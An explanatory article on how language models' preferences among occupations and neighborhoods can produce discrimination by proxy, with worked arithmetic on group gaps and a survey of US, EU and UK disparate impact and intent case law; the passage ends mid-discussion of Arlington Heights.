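# Discrimination by proxy in language models' preferences among occupations, neighborhoods and other neutral categories

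## What is discrimination by proxy, and how can a preference about jobs or places produce it?

Discrimination by proxy happens when a group loses out because of a characteristic its members are more likely to have. A bank that never asks about race can still turn down Black applicants more often than white ones if it rejects people from postcodes where Black applicants are more likely to live. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence, but it now applies to AI because employers, lenders and ordinary users ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to compare people and places.

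A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, on the basis of which the law restricts unequal treatment. A neutral category, such as an occupation, a neighborhood or a university, names no such characteristic. But men and women are unevenly distributed across occupations, as are racial groups across neighborhoods in most American cities, so a person's occupation or neighborhood often indicates their likely sex or race.

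A proxy is an input that correlates with membership in a protected group and can stand in for that membership. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, use the word for cases where the model never receives the protected attribute itself. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a bank whose system learns from twenty years of loan records that don't include skin colour. The system finds that borrowers from one postcode default more often, and the bank refuses the next applicant from there. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, the refusals disproportionately affect a racial group.

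Deleting the field for race does not help much when other fields carry the same information over again. Computer scientists call these redundant encodings. One 2009 study that Zuiderveen Borgesius cites could predict whether a Facebook user was gay from the share of his friends who said that they were. A further complication is that a proxy may be worth knowing about. Wu and Xiao give the example of a hospital deciding which of two patients to treat first, where one of them works in a dusty job. The job may track a protected group, and it may also say something true about the patient's health. (How closely a category has to track a group before it counts as a proxy is a matter for formal measures.)

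US law recognizes two forms of discrimination. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) describes disparate treatment as intentional harm based on a protected characteristic, and disparate impact as disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group from a seemingly neutral policy, regardless of intent. European law uses the terms direct and indirect discrimination. A model that never receives anyone's race or sex will mostly raise questions of disparate impact, and the answers depend on legal tests of what counts as a justification.

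### Where a model's preferences come from

A category preference is a language model's tendency to rate, choose or favor one neutral category over another. A model can acquire one without anyone programming it in, because developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text (pretraining), and the people who wrote that text praised some places and jobs and overlooked others.

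*The Perpetuation of the Racialized Ideology of Neighborhood Quality* analyzes 500,000 Craigslist rental listings from 16 US metropolitan areas. Landlords and agents tended to describe white and Asian neighborhoods more positively than others, and even high-income Black neighborhoods got less praise than poor white ones. A model can learn this pattern from listings that never mention race, because some district names appear with praise more often than others.

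The model can then turn this material into a ranking, even when no fact could settle the order. Kerche, Zook and Graham, in *The silicon gaze*, put 20.3 million forced comparisons to a ChatGPT model in 2025, including questions such as which of two New York neighborhoods has better pizza. They argue that the answers reflect how people have written about places more than any measured values, and that this favors the affluent, white and Western places with the longest written record. The prompt allowed only a place name as an answer, and a model free to say "it depends" might have shown weaker preferences, or none.

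Models pick up associations between jobs and sexes in the same way. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared the pretraining text of OLMo, a model whose developers publish their data, with what the model wrote. The balance of men and women across occupations in the text correlated strongly with the balance in the output. A model can link a job with women without rating the job lower, or rate it lower without making that link.

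After pretraining, developers train the model further on example answers and on human judgments about which of two answers is better. The evidence so far suggests that this stage mostly adds to the earlier preferences rather than removing them. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, wrote 4,442 prompts such as "choose a random popular butterfly" and placed each one in thirty everyday scenarios to test whether a model's favorite answer stayed the same. In OLMo 3, it did for 9.8% of the prompts after pretraining and for 12.6% at the end of all training. The share of prompts with a favorite that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. So the durable preferences were largely in place before the later training began. The prompts were not specifically about neighborhoods or careers, so it is only a reasonable guess that preferences among those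 develop the same way.

Human judgments also reach the model indirectly, because developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate human judges and score answers in their place. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten reward models and found that their values differed according to the pretrained model each was built from. The scores that stand in for human opinion therefore partly reflect the text used in pretraining.

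Training can amplify an imbalance in the human opinions a model learns from. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models on survey answers mixed in known proportions from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. On questions covered in training, models that answered directly sided with the group that supplied more examples at a rate higher than its share of those examples. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the excess, but they still favored the majority group.

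### Three cases that are easy to confuse

A model's category preference can show up when the model rates the category, judges a person who belongs to it, or advises a user.

When a model rates the category itself, it receives no description of any individual. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, asked seven models to rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in each of 186 neighborhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, on a scale from 1 to 10. The answers reflect both real information about crime and the stigma attached to a neighborhood's name. A low rating harms the people who live or trade in a neighborhood only once others act on it, as when a renter looks elsewhere or a visitor avoids the local shops.

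A model judges a person when, for example, a landlord asks it to choose between two prospective tenants, one of whom is a home health aide. The category is then one fact about somebody whose application is at stake. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models the same embezzlement case with either a doctor or a receptionist as the defendant. DeepSeek V3.1 sentenced the doctor to about a year more in prison (3.14 years against 2.08). Gemini 2.5 Flash was slightly harsher on the receptionist, the two ChatGPT models hardly distinguished them, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable prison sentences. These figures are rough, since they come from one story with ten valid runs per version. But they show why we can't infer how a model will treat a person from how it rates that person's category, since a model that rates doctors highly may punish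 a dishonest one more for that reason.

In mortgage lending, the proxy can be a neighborhood instead of an occupation. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gives models identical financial profiles from real applications and changes the neighborhood, without ever stating the applicant's race. However, the prompts describe the neighborhood's racial composition, so the category is much less neutral than a place name alone would be.

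In the remaining case, the model changes its advice because of who the user seems to be. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes users who mention a Kwanzaa celebration or write "no cap" and then get film recommendations that shift toward the matching stereotype. Here the proxy is a cue about the user, and the neutral category may appear only in the answer, as the job or district the model recommends. An estate agent who directs home seekers to different areas based on race is engaging in racial steering, and a chatbot that did so would raise the same concern.

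The change may be in how the model writes its answer rather than in what it recommends. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, added a line about the user to career questions and found that stating a high or low income changed the reading level of the answers in three small open models, while stating race or gender mostly did not. Models may also omit useful options from their advice. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they did so when they had a profile of the user to draw on, and that the chance of an omission varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. A model that responds to a stated gender is responding to gender directly rather than through a proxy.

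These cases need different tests. If an auditor changes the user's name and the advice stays the same, this suggests the model doesn't tailor its advice to names. But the model could still mark down a mostly Hispanic neighborhood for every user, and this test wouldn't detect it.

### How the preference becomes a group gap

In a hypothetical example, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer asks a model to shortlist applicants. Each application gives the applicant's current occupation but not their sex. The model shortlists 60% of the software developers and 30% of the home health aides.

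| | Men: applicants | Men: shortlisted | Women: applicants | Women: shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Home health aides | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 54 | 100 | 36 |

Men make the shortlist at a rate of 54% and women at 36%, even though the model treats men and women equally within each occupation. A female developer has the same 60% chance as a male one, and the 20 male aides have the same lower chance as the 80 female aides. The gap of 18 percentage points arises entirely because the model prefers developers and a larger share of the men are developers.

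The general rule for two categories takes a few lines. Write *a* for the rate at which the model shortlists developers and *b* for the rate at which it shortlists aides. Let *m* be the share of male applicants who are developers, and *f* the share of female applicants who are. Everyone else is an aide. Then:

- men's rate = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b* = *b* + *m* × (*a* − *b*)
- women's rate = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b* = *b* + *f* × (*a* − *b*)
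- men's rate − women's rate = (*a* − *b*) × (*m* − *f*)

The group gap equals the preference gap times the composition gap. In the example, the preference gap is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 and the composition gap is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the group gap is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. In terms of people, 60 more men than women hold the favored job, and holding it raises a person's chance of being shortlisted by 30 percentage points, so 18 more men than women are shortlisted.

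Because the gap is the product of two factors, it disappears if either is zero. If the model shortlisted both developers and aides at 45%, men and women would each be shortlisted at 45%, however segregated the two occupations were. If half of the men and half of the women were developers, both sexes would again be shortlisted at 45%, and their rates would stay equal however strongly the model preferred developers. The calculation is the same whether or not the employer has a good reason for the preference.

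The composition gap is the difference between the share of male applicants who are developers and the share of female applicants who are. It is not the same as the share of women in an occupation. Suppose that only 1 of the 100 men and 4 of the 100 women were aides, and the rest were developers. Aides would still be 80% women, as before, but the composition gap would shrink to 0.03 and the group gap to 0.9 of a percentage point. The same model with the same preference can therefore produce a large disparity for one employer and a negligible one for another.

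The rule also applies only if the model treats men and women in the same occupation alike. Real applications contain other clues to an applicant's sex, such as first names or career breaks, and a model may respond to those too. If it shortlisted female aides at 25% while male aides stayed at 30%, the women's overall rate would fall to 32% and the gap would widen to 22 points. Eighteen of those points would still come from the preference between occupations, and four from treating male and female aides differently. With more than two categories, the gap from the preference is still the model's rate for each category multiplied by the difference between the two groups' shares in it, summed over all the categories.

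The same arithmetic can put men or a majority group at a disadvantage. If the model preferred aides to developers by the same margin, the men in the example would be at 36% and the women at 54%. Such preferences do occur. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had OLMo 3 write short life stories of fictional workers in 15 occupations and scored how much social esteem each story conveyed. Teachers scored highest, followed by professors and nurses, and mechanics scored lowest. When the prompts stated the worker's gender, the gap between teachers and mechanics was 2.15 standard deviations, about ten times the gap between women and men in the model before its later training (0.20). The study measured esteem in stories, not hiring decisions, but a screening model that carried this ranking over to a pool of nurses and mechanics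 would put men at a disadvantage, since most mechanics are men and most nurses are women. Similarly, in the United States, a preference for city addresses over rural ones would tend to count against white applicants, who are the majority and are more likely than others to live in the countryside.

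## What does disparate impact law ask, and when does business necessity excuse a practice?

An employer whose model shortlists 54% of the men and 36% of the women has not necessarily broken the law. US courts decide disparate impact cases by working through three questions, and the burden of proof switches sides with each one. In employment cases, these questions come from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute against discrimination at work.

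| Question | Who must prove it | What they would argue in the shortlisting example |
|---|---|---|
| Does an identified practice cause a disparity between groups? | The applicant | The preference for developers over aides produces the 18-point gap |
| Is the practice job related and consistent with business necessity? | The employer | Developers do the advertised job better than aides |
| Would another practice serve the employer as well, with a smaller disparity? | The applicant | A skills test would find equally good staff and shortlist more women |

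An applicant who fails on the first question loses. Otherwise, the applicant wins if the employer fails on the second. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win on the third by proposing a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

### How the courts built the test

The doctrine begins with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a power station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it put Black workers only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the all-white departments. When the company dropped that rule, it began requiring a high school diploma for transfers out of Labor. On the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished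 high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In a separate case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included Duke Power's two.

The company had never studied whether diplomas or test scores predicted good work. A vice president testified only that the requirements would improve the general quality of the workforce. White employees whom the company had hired without diplomas before the requirement were doing their jobs well and winning promotions. The Court ruled against both requirements. It accepted that Duke Power, which paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school, might have meant no harm, but it held that good intent does not excuse a requirement unrelated to the job. A test must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract." An employer whose model favored software developers for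 every vacancy, including those that involve no software, would face the same objection.

Six years later, in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a physical proxy. Dianne Rawlinson, a correctional psychology graduate, weighed too little to become a prison guard in Alabama. State law set minimums of 5 feet 2 inches and 120 pounds, which together ruled out 41.13% of women and less than 1% of men. Alabama argued that height and weight stood in for strength, which guards need. But the state had no evidence of how much strength the job required or how well height and weight measured strength. The Court pointed out that Alabama could test applicants' strength directly.

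Alabama lost *Dothard* because it brought no proof that height indicated the strength guards need. The ruling did not outlaw proxies. Justice Rehnquist, who agreed with the result, wrote that better evidence might have justified a minimum height, and that Alabama might have done better to argue that guards need to look strong. An employer whose model treats a person's current occupation as a sign of programming skill is in much the same position as Alabama, and its practice would be even harder to defend because programming skill is easy to test.

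These cases concerned fixed rules, but a language model's judgment of an applicant is more like a supervisor's impression. The U.S. Supreme Court considered that kind of judgment in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). Clara Watson, who was Black, lost four promotions to white candidates at a bank that had no formal criteria and relied on the judgment of white supervisors. The Court held that employees can challenge subjective decisions for their disparate impact. Otherwise, an employer could have avoided the doctrine by replacing a diploma requirement with subjective judgments it didn't explain.

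The Court then made such claims much harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries where nonwhite workers held most of the unskilled jobs and white workers most of the skilled ones. It held that a practice need only serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way", and that the employee must disprove the employer's justification. In response, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which returned the burden of proof to the employer and restored the older idea of business necessity.

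Congress did not define that idea exactly. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *El v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (2007) that members could not agree on a definition. They agreed only to overrule *Wards Cove* and return to the earlier cases, which were not entirely consistent. Supporters and opponents of a strict standard both claimed victory.

### What counts as a disparity

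Disparities are usually screened with the four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The selection rate ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate of favorable outcomes divided by the favored group's rate, and agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. In the shortlisting example the ratio is 36 / 54 = 0.67, so the employer fails. The high school completion rates in *Griggs* give a ratio of 12 / 34 = 0.35. In *Dothard*, about 59% of women met Alabama's height and weight minimums, compared with nearly all men, for a ratio of about 0.59.

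The 0.80 threshold does not decide a case, though. The guidelines recognize that smaller gaps can matter and that larger ones can reflect small numbers. If the employer had received half as many applications and the model had shortlisted 27 of 50 men and 18 of 50 women, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance would be a more plausible explanation.

Courts often measure this by dividing the gap by its standard deviation, the typical size of the gaps that chance alone would produce. In the original example the overall shortlisting rate is 0.45, so with 100 applicants of each sex:

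- standard deviation of the gap = √(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.070
- observed gap = 0.18, or about 2.6 standard deviations

The Supreme Court suggested in 1977 that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation. The same calculation for three hypothetical pools shows how much this test's results can differ from those of the four-fifths guideline.

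| Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Selection rate ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 0.67 | 1.8 |
| 54 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.67 | 2.6 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 |

The smallest pool fails the four-fifths guideline, but its gap could easily be luck. If there were no underlying difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about 7% of the time. The largest pool passes comfortably, even though its gap is very unlikely to be luck. The distinction between a gap's size and its statistical significance matters more for a model than for a human recruiter, because an auditor can feed a model thousands of invented applications and make almost any difference statistically significant. Someone then has to judge whether a gap of two percentage points is large enough to matter.

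The ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. If a model accepted 98% of men and 80% of women, the ratio of acceptance rates would be 0.82, above the threshold, but the model would reject women at ten times the rate of men.

The size of a disparity depends on who is counted, and the right comparison group varies from case to case. In *Dothard*, Alabama objected that Rawlinson had used national figures on height and weight rather than data on actual applicants. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the national figures, partly because women who knew they were too short or too light might never have applied. Aides might likewise not apply if they heard that a model screened them out.

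Finally, the 1991 Act requires the applicant to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity. If the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could matter a good deal for language models, because a model may combine an applicant's occupation, address and university into a single score with no record of how much each contributed. An employer might reply that the elements can be separated, because anyone with access to the model can change only the occupation and see how the score changes. If a court agreed, the applicant would have to get access to the model and run that test.

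### How much evidence business necessity takes

Douglas El's case shows how much a disparate impact claim depends on evidence. In January 2000 a company that drove disabled passengers for SEPTA, Philadelphia's public transport authority, hired El as a driver. Within weeks a background check found a 40-year-old conviction for second-degree murder. El was 15 when the killing took place during a gang fight, and he said he had not fired the shot. He had served three and a half years and had no other violent offense. SEPTA's contract barred anyone with a violent conviction, however old, and the company dismissed him. El sued, arguing that the rule had a disparate impact because Black and Hispanic applicants are more likely than white applicants to have convictions.

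The Third Circuit drew two lessons from *Griggs*, *Dothard* and the cases between them. An employer cannot rely on common sense to show that a criterion predicts what it is supposed to predict. It also cannot demand more of a good quality than the job requires by arguing that more is always better. But an employer may still prefer the applicant most likely to do the job well, and its criterion need not be perfect. SEPTA's rule was about risk, so the court required SEPTA to show that the rule accurately separated applicants who posed an unacceptable risk from those who did not.

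*What Defines “Business Necessity” in the Discrimination Context?* (Grossman, 2002) describes a lawsuit by five women who failed to run 1.5 miles fast enough to qualify for SEPTA's transit police. The Third Circuit held that a cutoff must measure the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully. It later added that SEPTA did not have to accept applicants with only a 5% to 20% chance of success. Neither ruling gives an employer much help with a ranking, which rewards more of a quality even above the minimum. An employer using a model to rank applicants would need evidence that higher-ranked applicants perform better, not just that everyone above some line is competent.

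SEPTA won because of its experts. Its statistics followed released prisoners for only three years, so they were weak evidence about a man who had stayed out of trouble for 40. But one of its experts, the criminologist Alfred Blumstein, wrote that people with old violent convictions remain at least somewhat more likely to commit violence than people with none, though the difference may be small, and that criminologists cannot reliably tell who will reoffend. The judges thought a small difference was enough, because drivers were often alone with vulnerable passengers. El had not hired an expert or questioned SEPTA's. The court said that if he had produced an expert who testified that the extra risk eventually disappears, a jury would have had to decide the question.

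El's lawyers questioned eight current or former employees whom SEPTA had named as knowledgeable about the rule, including the man who drafted it. None could explain why some crimes led to a lifetime ban and others to a seven-year ban. The judges found this troubling but not decisive, because Title VII required SEPTA only to justify the rule when El challenged it, even if SEPTA had written it carelessly.

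By that reasoning, an employer that has no idea why its language model prefers developers could still win by showing that the preference predicts performance in the job. A careful development process would not justify a preference that predicts nothing. The difficulty for the employer is that the evidence has to concern the job it is filling. In *Green v. Missouri Pacific Railroad*, a 1975 case that the Third Circuit distinguished, another appeals court rejected a railroad's policy of refusing to employ anyone convicted of more than a minor traffic offense. The railroad had applied the policy to an applicant for an office job, whose conviction for refusing the draft had little bearing on the work.

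El also lost on the third question. He bore the burden of showing that an alternative would serve SEPTA's purpose as effectively and exclude fewer minority applicants, and he produced no evidence of one. He could not simply have proposed that SEPTA consider each applicant individually and assumed that this would exclude fewer of them. An applicant who wants an employer to drop occupation from its model's inputs likewise needs figures showing who would make the shortlist without it and how well they would do the job.

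### Precedents about places and jobs

The closest precedent for a preference among places is the Third Circuit's *Newark Branch, NAACP v. Town of Harrison* (1991). Harrison, New Jersey, borders Newark and gave municipal jobs only to its own residents. About 0.2% of Harrison's residents were Black, compared with about 60% of Newark's. The town had never employed a Black person, apart from one education specialist whom the school board had hired. Private employers in Harrison could recruit from anywhere, and 22.1% of their workers were Black.

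The town of Harrison argued that most New Jersey towns favored residents, so Black applicants could get municipal jobs where they lived. The judges answered that an employer may not exclude a group on the grounds that other employers would hire its members. The same reasoning applies to an employer that says its model's bias against one district will even out because other employers' models favor that district. The judges also accepted a four-county labor market, with about 215,000 Black workers, as the pool for comparison.

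Harrison's justifications were plausible. Police officers and firefighters who live nearby can respond quickly to emergencies, and local workers might be more loyal and less often late. But the town supported its claims about loyalty and punctuality only with its officials' beliefs, and it could address emergencies by setting a maximum response time or distance, which would let in applicants from neighboring areas. The court's order allowed Harrison to require police officers and firefighters to live within fifteen miles after appointment. Harrison lost under the lenient standard of *Wards Cove*, which Congress replaced four months later, so the same evidence would presumably fail under the 1991 Act too.

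The same court ruled against a similar rule in 2011. According to Business Insurance's *NJ fire departments residency requirement for applicants invalidated* (2011), North Hudson's fire service, which covered five New Jersey towns, took applications only from residents but let firefighters live anywhere once hired. That freedom to move makes it hard to argue that firefighters must live close to the station.

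White applicants can also bring these claims. Newark turned down a white man for a job as a housing analyst because he lived in nearby Rutherford. He argued that the city's residency rule had a disparate impact on white, non-Hispanic applicants. The trial court ruled for the city, but the Third Circuit revived his case in *Meditz v. City of Newark* (2011), partly because the relevant labor market was still in dispute.

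A model that scores some neighborhoods lower might shift enough applicants below the cutoff to create a disparity, even though it would not exclude their residents as completely as Harrison did. The employer would then have to explain what an address has to do with the job, which Harrison couldn't do.

Employers have been more successful in defending preferences among occupations, at least in disputes over pay. Washington State based its employees' salaries partly on surveys of pay at about 2,700 other employers. In 1974 it commissioned a study that scored jobs on knowledge and skills, mental demands, accountability and working conditions. Jobs that were at least 70% female paid about 20% less than jobs with similar scores that were at least 70% male. Two unions sued on behalf of about 15,500 workers and won at trial.

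The Ninth Circuit reversed in *AFSCME v. State of Washington* (1985). It held that the disparate impact test applies to a specific, clearly defined practice, such as a diploma requirement. The court considered market-based pay too complex to count as one practice because it came out of surveys, hearings, budget proposals and votes in the legislature. It added that Title VII did not oblige the state to correct an inequality it had not created. The unions asked for a rehearing by a larger panel, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed the request because the parties had settled.

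An employer could likewise argue that its model learned to value developers above aides from a labor market and a culture that the employer didn't create. This argument seems weak if the model is used to shortlist applicants. Duke Power lost even though it hadn't created North Carolina's segregated schools. Running every application through one model is also a far more specific practice than years of salary surveys and budget votes, and the 1991 Act has since allowed courts to treat a decision process as a single practice if its parts can't be separated. The argument is stronger if the model recommends salaries from market data, which is close to what Washington did.

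In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act of 1968 also covers disparate impact. A Dallas nonprofit had claimed that a state agency awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court required "robust causality", meaning that a plaintiff must connect the disparity to a particular policy of the defendant and cannot rely on the imbalance alone. The following year a trial judge dismissed the nonprofit's claim because it had blamed the agency's discretion in general without identifying a specific practice. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the federal housing department proposed in 2026 to rescind its own disparate impact rule.

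Under the robust causality requirement, a claim would fail if it showed only that Black and white users of a housing chatbot ended up in different districts, since their budgets or workplaces might explain the difference. The requirement would be less of an obstacle if the claimant could show that the chatbot ranked a district lower because of its name. The dispute would then be about whether the ranking served a valid purpose and what could replace it. In another housing case, a New Jersey town planned to clear an area whose low-income residents were largely Black and Latino. According to Harvard Law School's *Third Circuit finds prima facie evidence of disparate impact* (2011), the judges found enough statistical evidence of disparate impact for the case to go ahead. They also accepted the town's justification, but the case continued because the town might have been able to redevelop the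 area while displacing fewer people.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe and the UK

Under the European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts a racial or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The UK's Equality Act 2010 requires "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim", which British courts read in much the same way.

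The European test resembles business necessity, but it assigns the burden of proof differently. In the United States the applicant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. In Europe the employer or landlord must prove that the practice was necessary, which depends partly on whether a milder measure was available. European judges also weigh the harm to the group against the aim, so they can reject a practice as too harmful even when no other method would work as well.

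The European Court of Justice applied this test to a neighborhood in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015). To prevent tampering, an electricity company had mounted its meters about six meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, and at under two meters elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district complained that she could not read her meter. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and left the final decision to the Bulgarian judges. But it told them to consider whether the company had milder options, and suggested that even if it did not, the practice was disproportionate because it stigmatized a whole district and kept customers from checking their bills. The court also let the shopkeeper bring her claim although she was not Roma, which is relevant to language models because many of the people who lose out when a model rates a neighborhood lower are also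 outside the group associated with it.

Zuiderveen Borgesius gives an example in which the problem comes from the aim an employer chooses. A company trains a system to find good employees, which it defines as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work and suffer more from train delays, the system will give them lower scores, even if they are better at everything else. Punctuality is a legitimate aim, and the system may predict it accurately, but under a proportionality test the company would still have to explain why punctuality should count for so much. A US employer would have to show that punctuality matters for the particular job, which is easy for a bus driver but harder for a programmer with flexible hours.

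Europe has no equivalent of the four-fifths guideline. A 1999 case, *Seymour-Smith*, concerned a British rule that protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. The condition was met by 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women, a ratio of 0.89. The European Court of Justice doubted that this gap alone was enough, but said that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for years. When the case returned to Britain, a majority of the law lords found a sufficient disparity but accepted the government's justification.

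In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants had to show that a test put their group at a disadvantage, but not why it did. Ethnic minority and older civil servants had passed the test, which was required for promotion, at lower rates than others, and nobody knew the reason. The ruling helps anyone challenging a language model, because a model's scores can be very hard to explain even when they are easy to compare.

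### Does the doctrine push employers toward quotas?

Critics have long argued that disparate impact law pushes employers toward quotas. Few criteria select every group at the same rate, and proving that a criterion predicts job performance takes time, money and expert witnesses. An employer might find it cheaper to hire by quota and avoid any disparity. Justice O'Connor took this danger seriously in a part of her *Watson* opinion that three other justices joined. She thought that extending the doctrine to subjective judgments could leave employers with no good choice, because judgments of qualities like leadership or tact are particularly hard to validate.

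Her answer was to set demanding standards of proof for plaintiffs, who would have to identify the practice and show that it caused the disparity. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* opinion presents such standards as the safeguard against quotas and cites a clause of Title VII under which employers don't have to give any group preferential treatment because of a numerical imbalance. Three years later Congress kept the requirement that plaintiffs identify a practice but put the burden of proving business necessity back on the employer, which removed some of the protection the Court had given employers in *Wards Cove*.

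A quota would also be a poor defense. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees failed a promotion exam more often than white employees, and the state then promoted enough Black candidates to produce a favorable overall result. The Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the exam, because Title VII protects each person whom an unjustified test screens out. Similarly, an employer whose model shortlists too few women couldn't defend the model by evening out the numbers at the interview stage. If it chose people by sex to do so, the men it passed over could claim intentional discrimination.

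Still, most disparities never reach a court, and an employer that keeps its final numbers even is less likely to be sued. The legal replies show that quotas are risky, but not that employers avoid them, and the opinions contain little evidence about what employers do. The incentive to use quotas depends heavily on what it costs to validate a practice. Testing one diploma requirement against job performance is manageable, but a model may have a preference about every occupation, district and university that appears in an application. An employer that could not afford to test them all could instead withhold from the model any field it cannot connect to the job, which is lawful and involves no quota.

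## When does relying on a proxy count as intentional discrimination?

Business necessity is a defense to a disparate impact claim but not to a claim of intentional discrimination, so the outcome of a case can depend on whether a court treats the use of a proxy as intentional. In the United States, that depends mainly on why the decision maker chose the proxy. Using a category is intentional discrimination if the decision maker chose it because of its link to a protected group, not merely in spite of that link.

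### In spite of, or because of

The distinction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Helen Feeney had worked for the state for twelve years when, in 1971, she earned the second-highest exam score for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners. But Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed above everyone else, which put her behind five men. On a 1973 exam she placed behind twelve male veterans, eleven of whom had lower scores. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, largely because the country had never drafted women, and also because the armed forces had long restricted how many could enlist.

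Feeney argued that the legislature must have intended a result this predictable. The Court accepted that legislators knew most veterans were men, but it held that this knowledge did not prove intent. Feeney had to show that Massachusetts chose or reaffirmed the policy at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," the harm to women, and the Court found no sign that it had. The preference began as help for a small group of aging Civil War veterans, and the state had always extended it to women who served. By Justice Stevens's count, it disadvantaged 1,867,000 men and 2,954,000 women, so men were about 39% of the total.

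Justice Marshall disagreed, noting that 47% of the state's adult men were veterans, compared with 0.8% of its adult women. He would have made Massachusetts prove that sex played no part in its choice. Until 1971, the state exempted jobs "especially calling for women" from the preference, which in practice left women in low-grade clerical and secretarial work. Marshall took this as evidence that legislators understood whom the rule would exclude. Most other states gave veterans a few extra exam points, which did far less damage to women's chances. The majority conceded that an inevitable effect supports a strong inference of intent, but thought the law's history outweighed it.

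Under *Feeney*'s reasoning, an employer that keeps using a language model after an audit shows that it disadvantages women has not necessarily intended the disadvantage, unless it kept the model because of the audit result. But *Feeney* was a constitutional case about a government, and the Constitution has no disparate impact rule. An ordinary employer could win on intent and still lose under the three-step test for disparate impact.

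In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hazen Paper Company v. Biggins* (1993), the proxy was pension status, which tends to rise with age. The company hired Walter Biggins at 52 and fired him at 62, apparently a few weeks before he completed the ten years of service his pension required. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), a 35-year-old replaced him. The appeals court thought a jury could find his age "inextricably intertwined" with the decision, because if he had been younger, he would not have been so close to a pension.

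The justices unanimously rejected that argument. Age and years of service are "analytically distinct", since someone hired at 25 would qualify at 35, while someone hired at 60 would have no pension at 65. An employer that fires people to save on pensions may break pension law, but it isn't necessarily acting on the stereotype that age discrimination law targets, that older workers are less competent. The Court left room for liability if an employer uses pension status as a proxy for age, for example by firing workers close to a pension in order to remove older ones. It sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider the remaining evidence of age bias.

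The same dismissal can therefore be age discrimination or not, depending on what the employer intended. Similarly, a model that marks down applicants with thirty years of experience may have learned to associate long experience with high salary demands or with old age, and its scores could look identical either way.

### Proving a purpose

Few people say they chose a rule to exclude a group. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp.* (1977) explains how courts can infer that purpose from circumstances. A nonprofit wanted to build subsidized housing in a Chicago suburb, but the village refused to change the land's single-family zoning. Minorities were 18% of the area's population but 40% of the people whose incomes would have qualified them for the housing.

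The Court began with that unequal effect and then considered other evidence: the history behind the decision, the events leading up to it, departures from the usual procedure or criteria, and what officials said at the time. Little of this evidence suggested that race had motivated the decision. The village had zoned the area for single-family homes since 1959, and it held two extra hearings on the request. The minutes dealt almost entirely with zoning. The Court found it curious that nobody had asked the village's planner for an opinion, but the nonprofit had not shown that the planner normally gave one.

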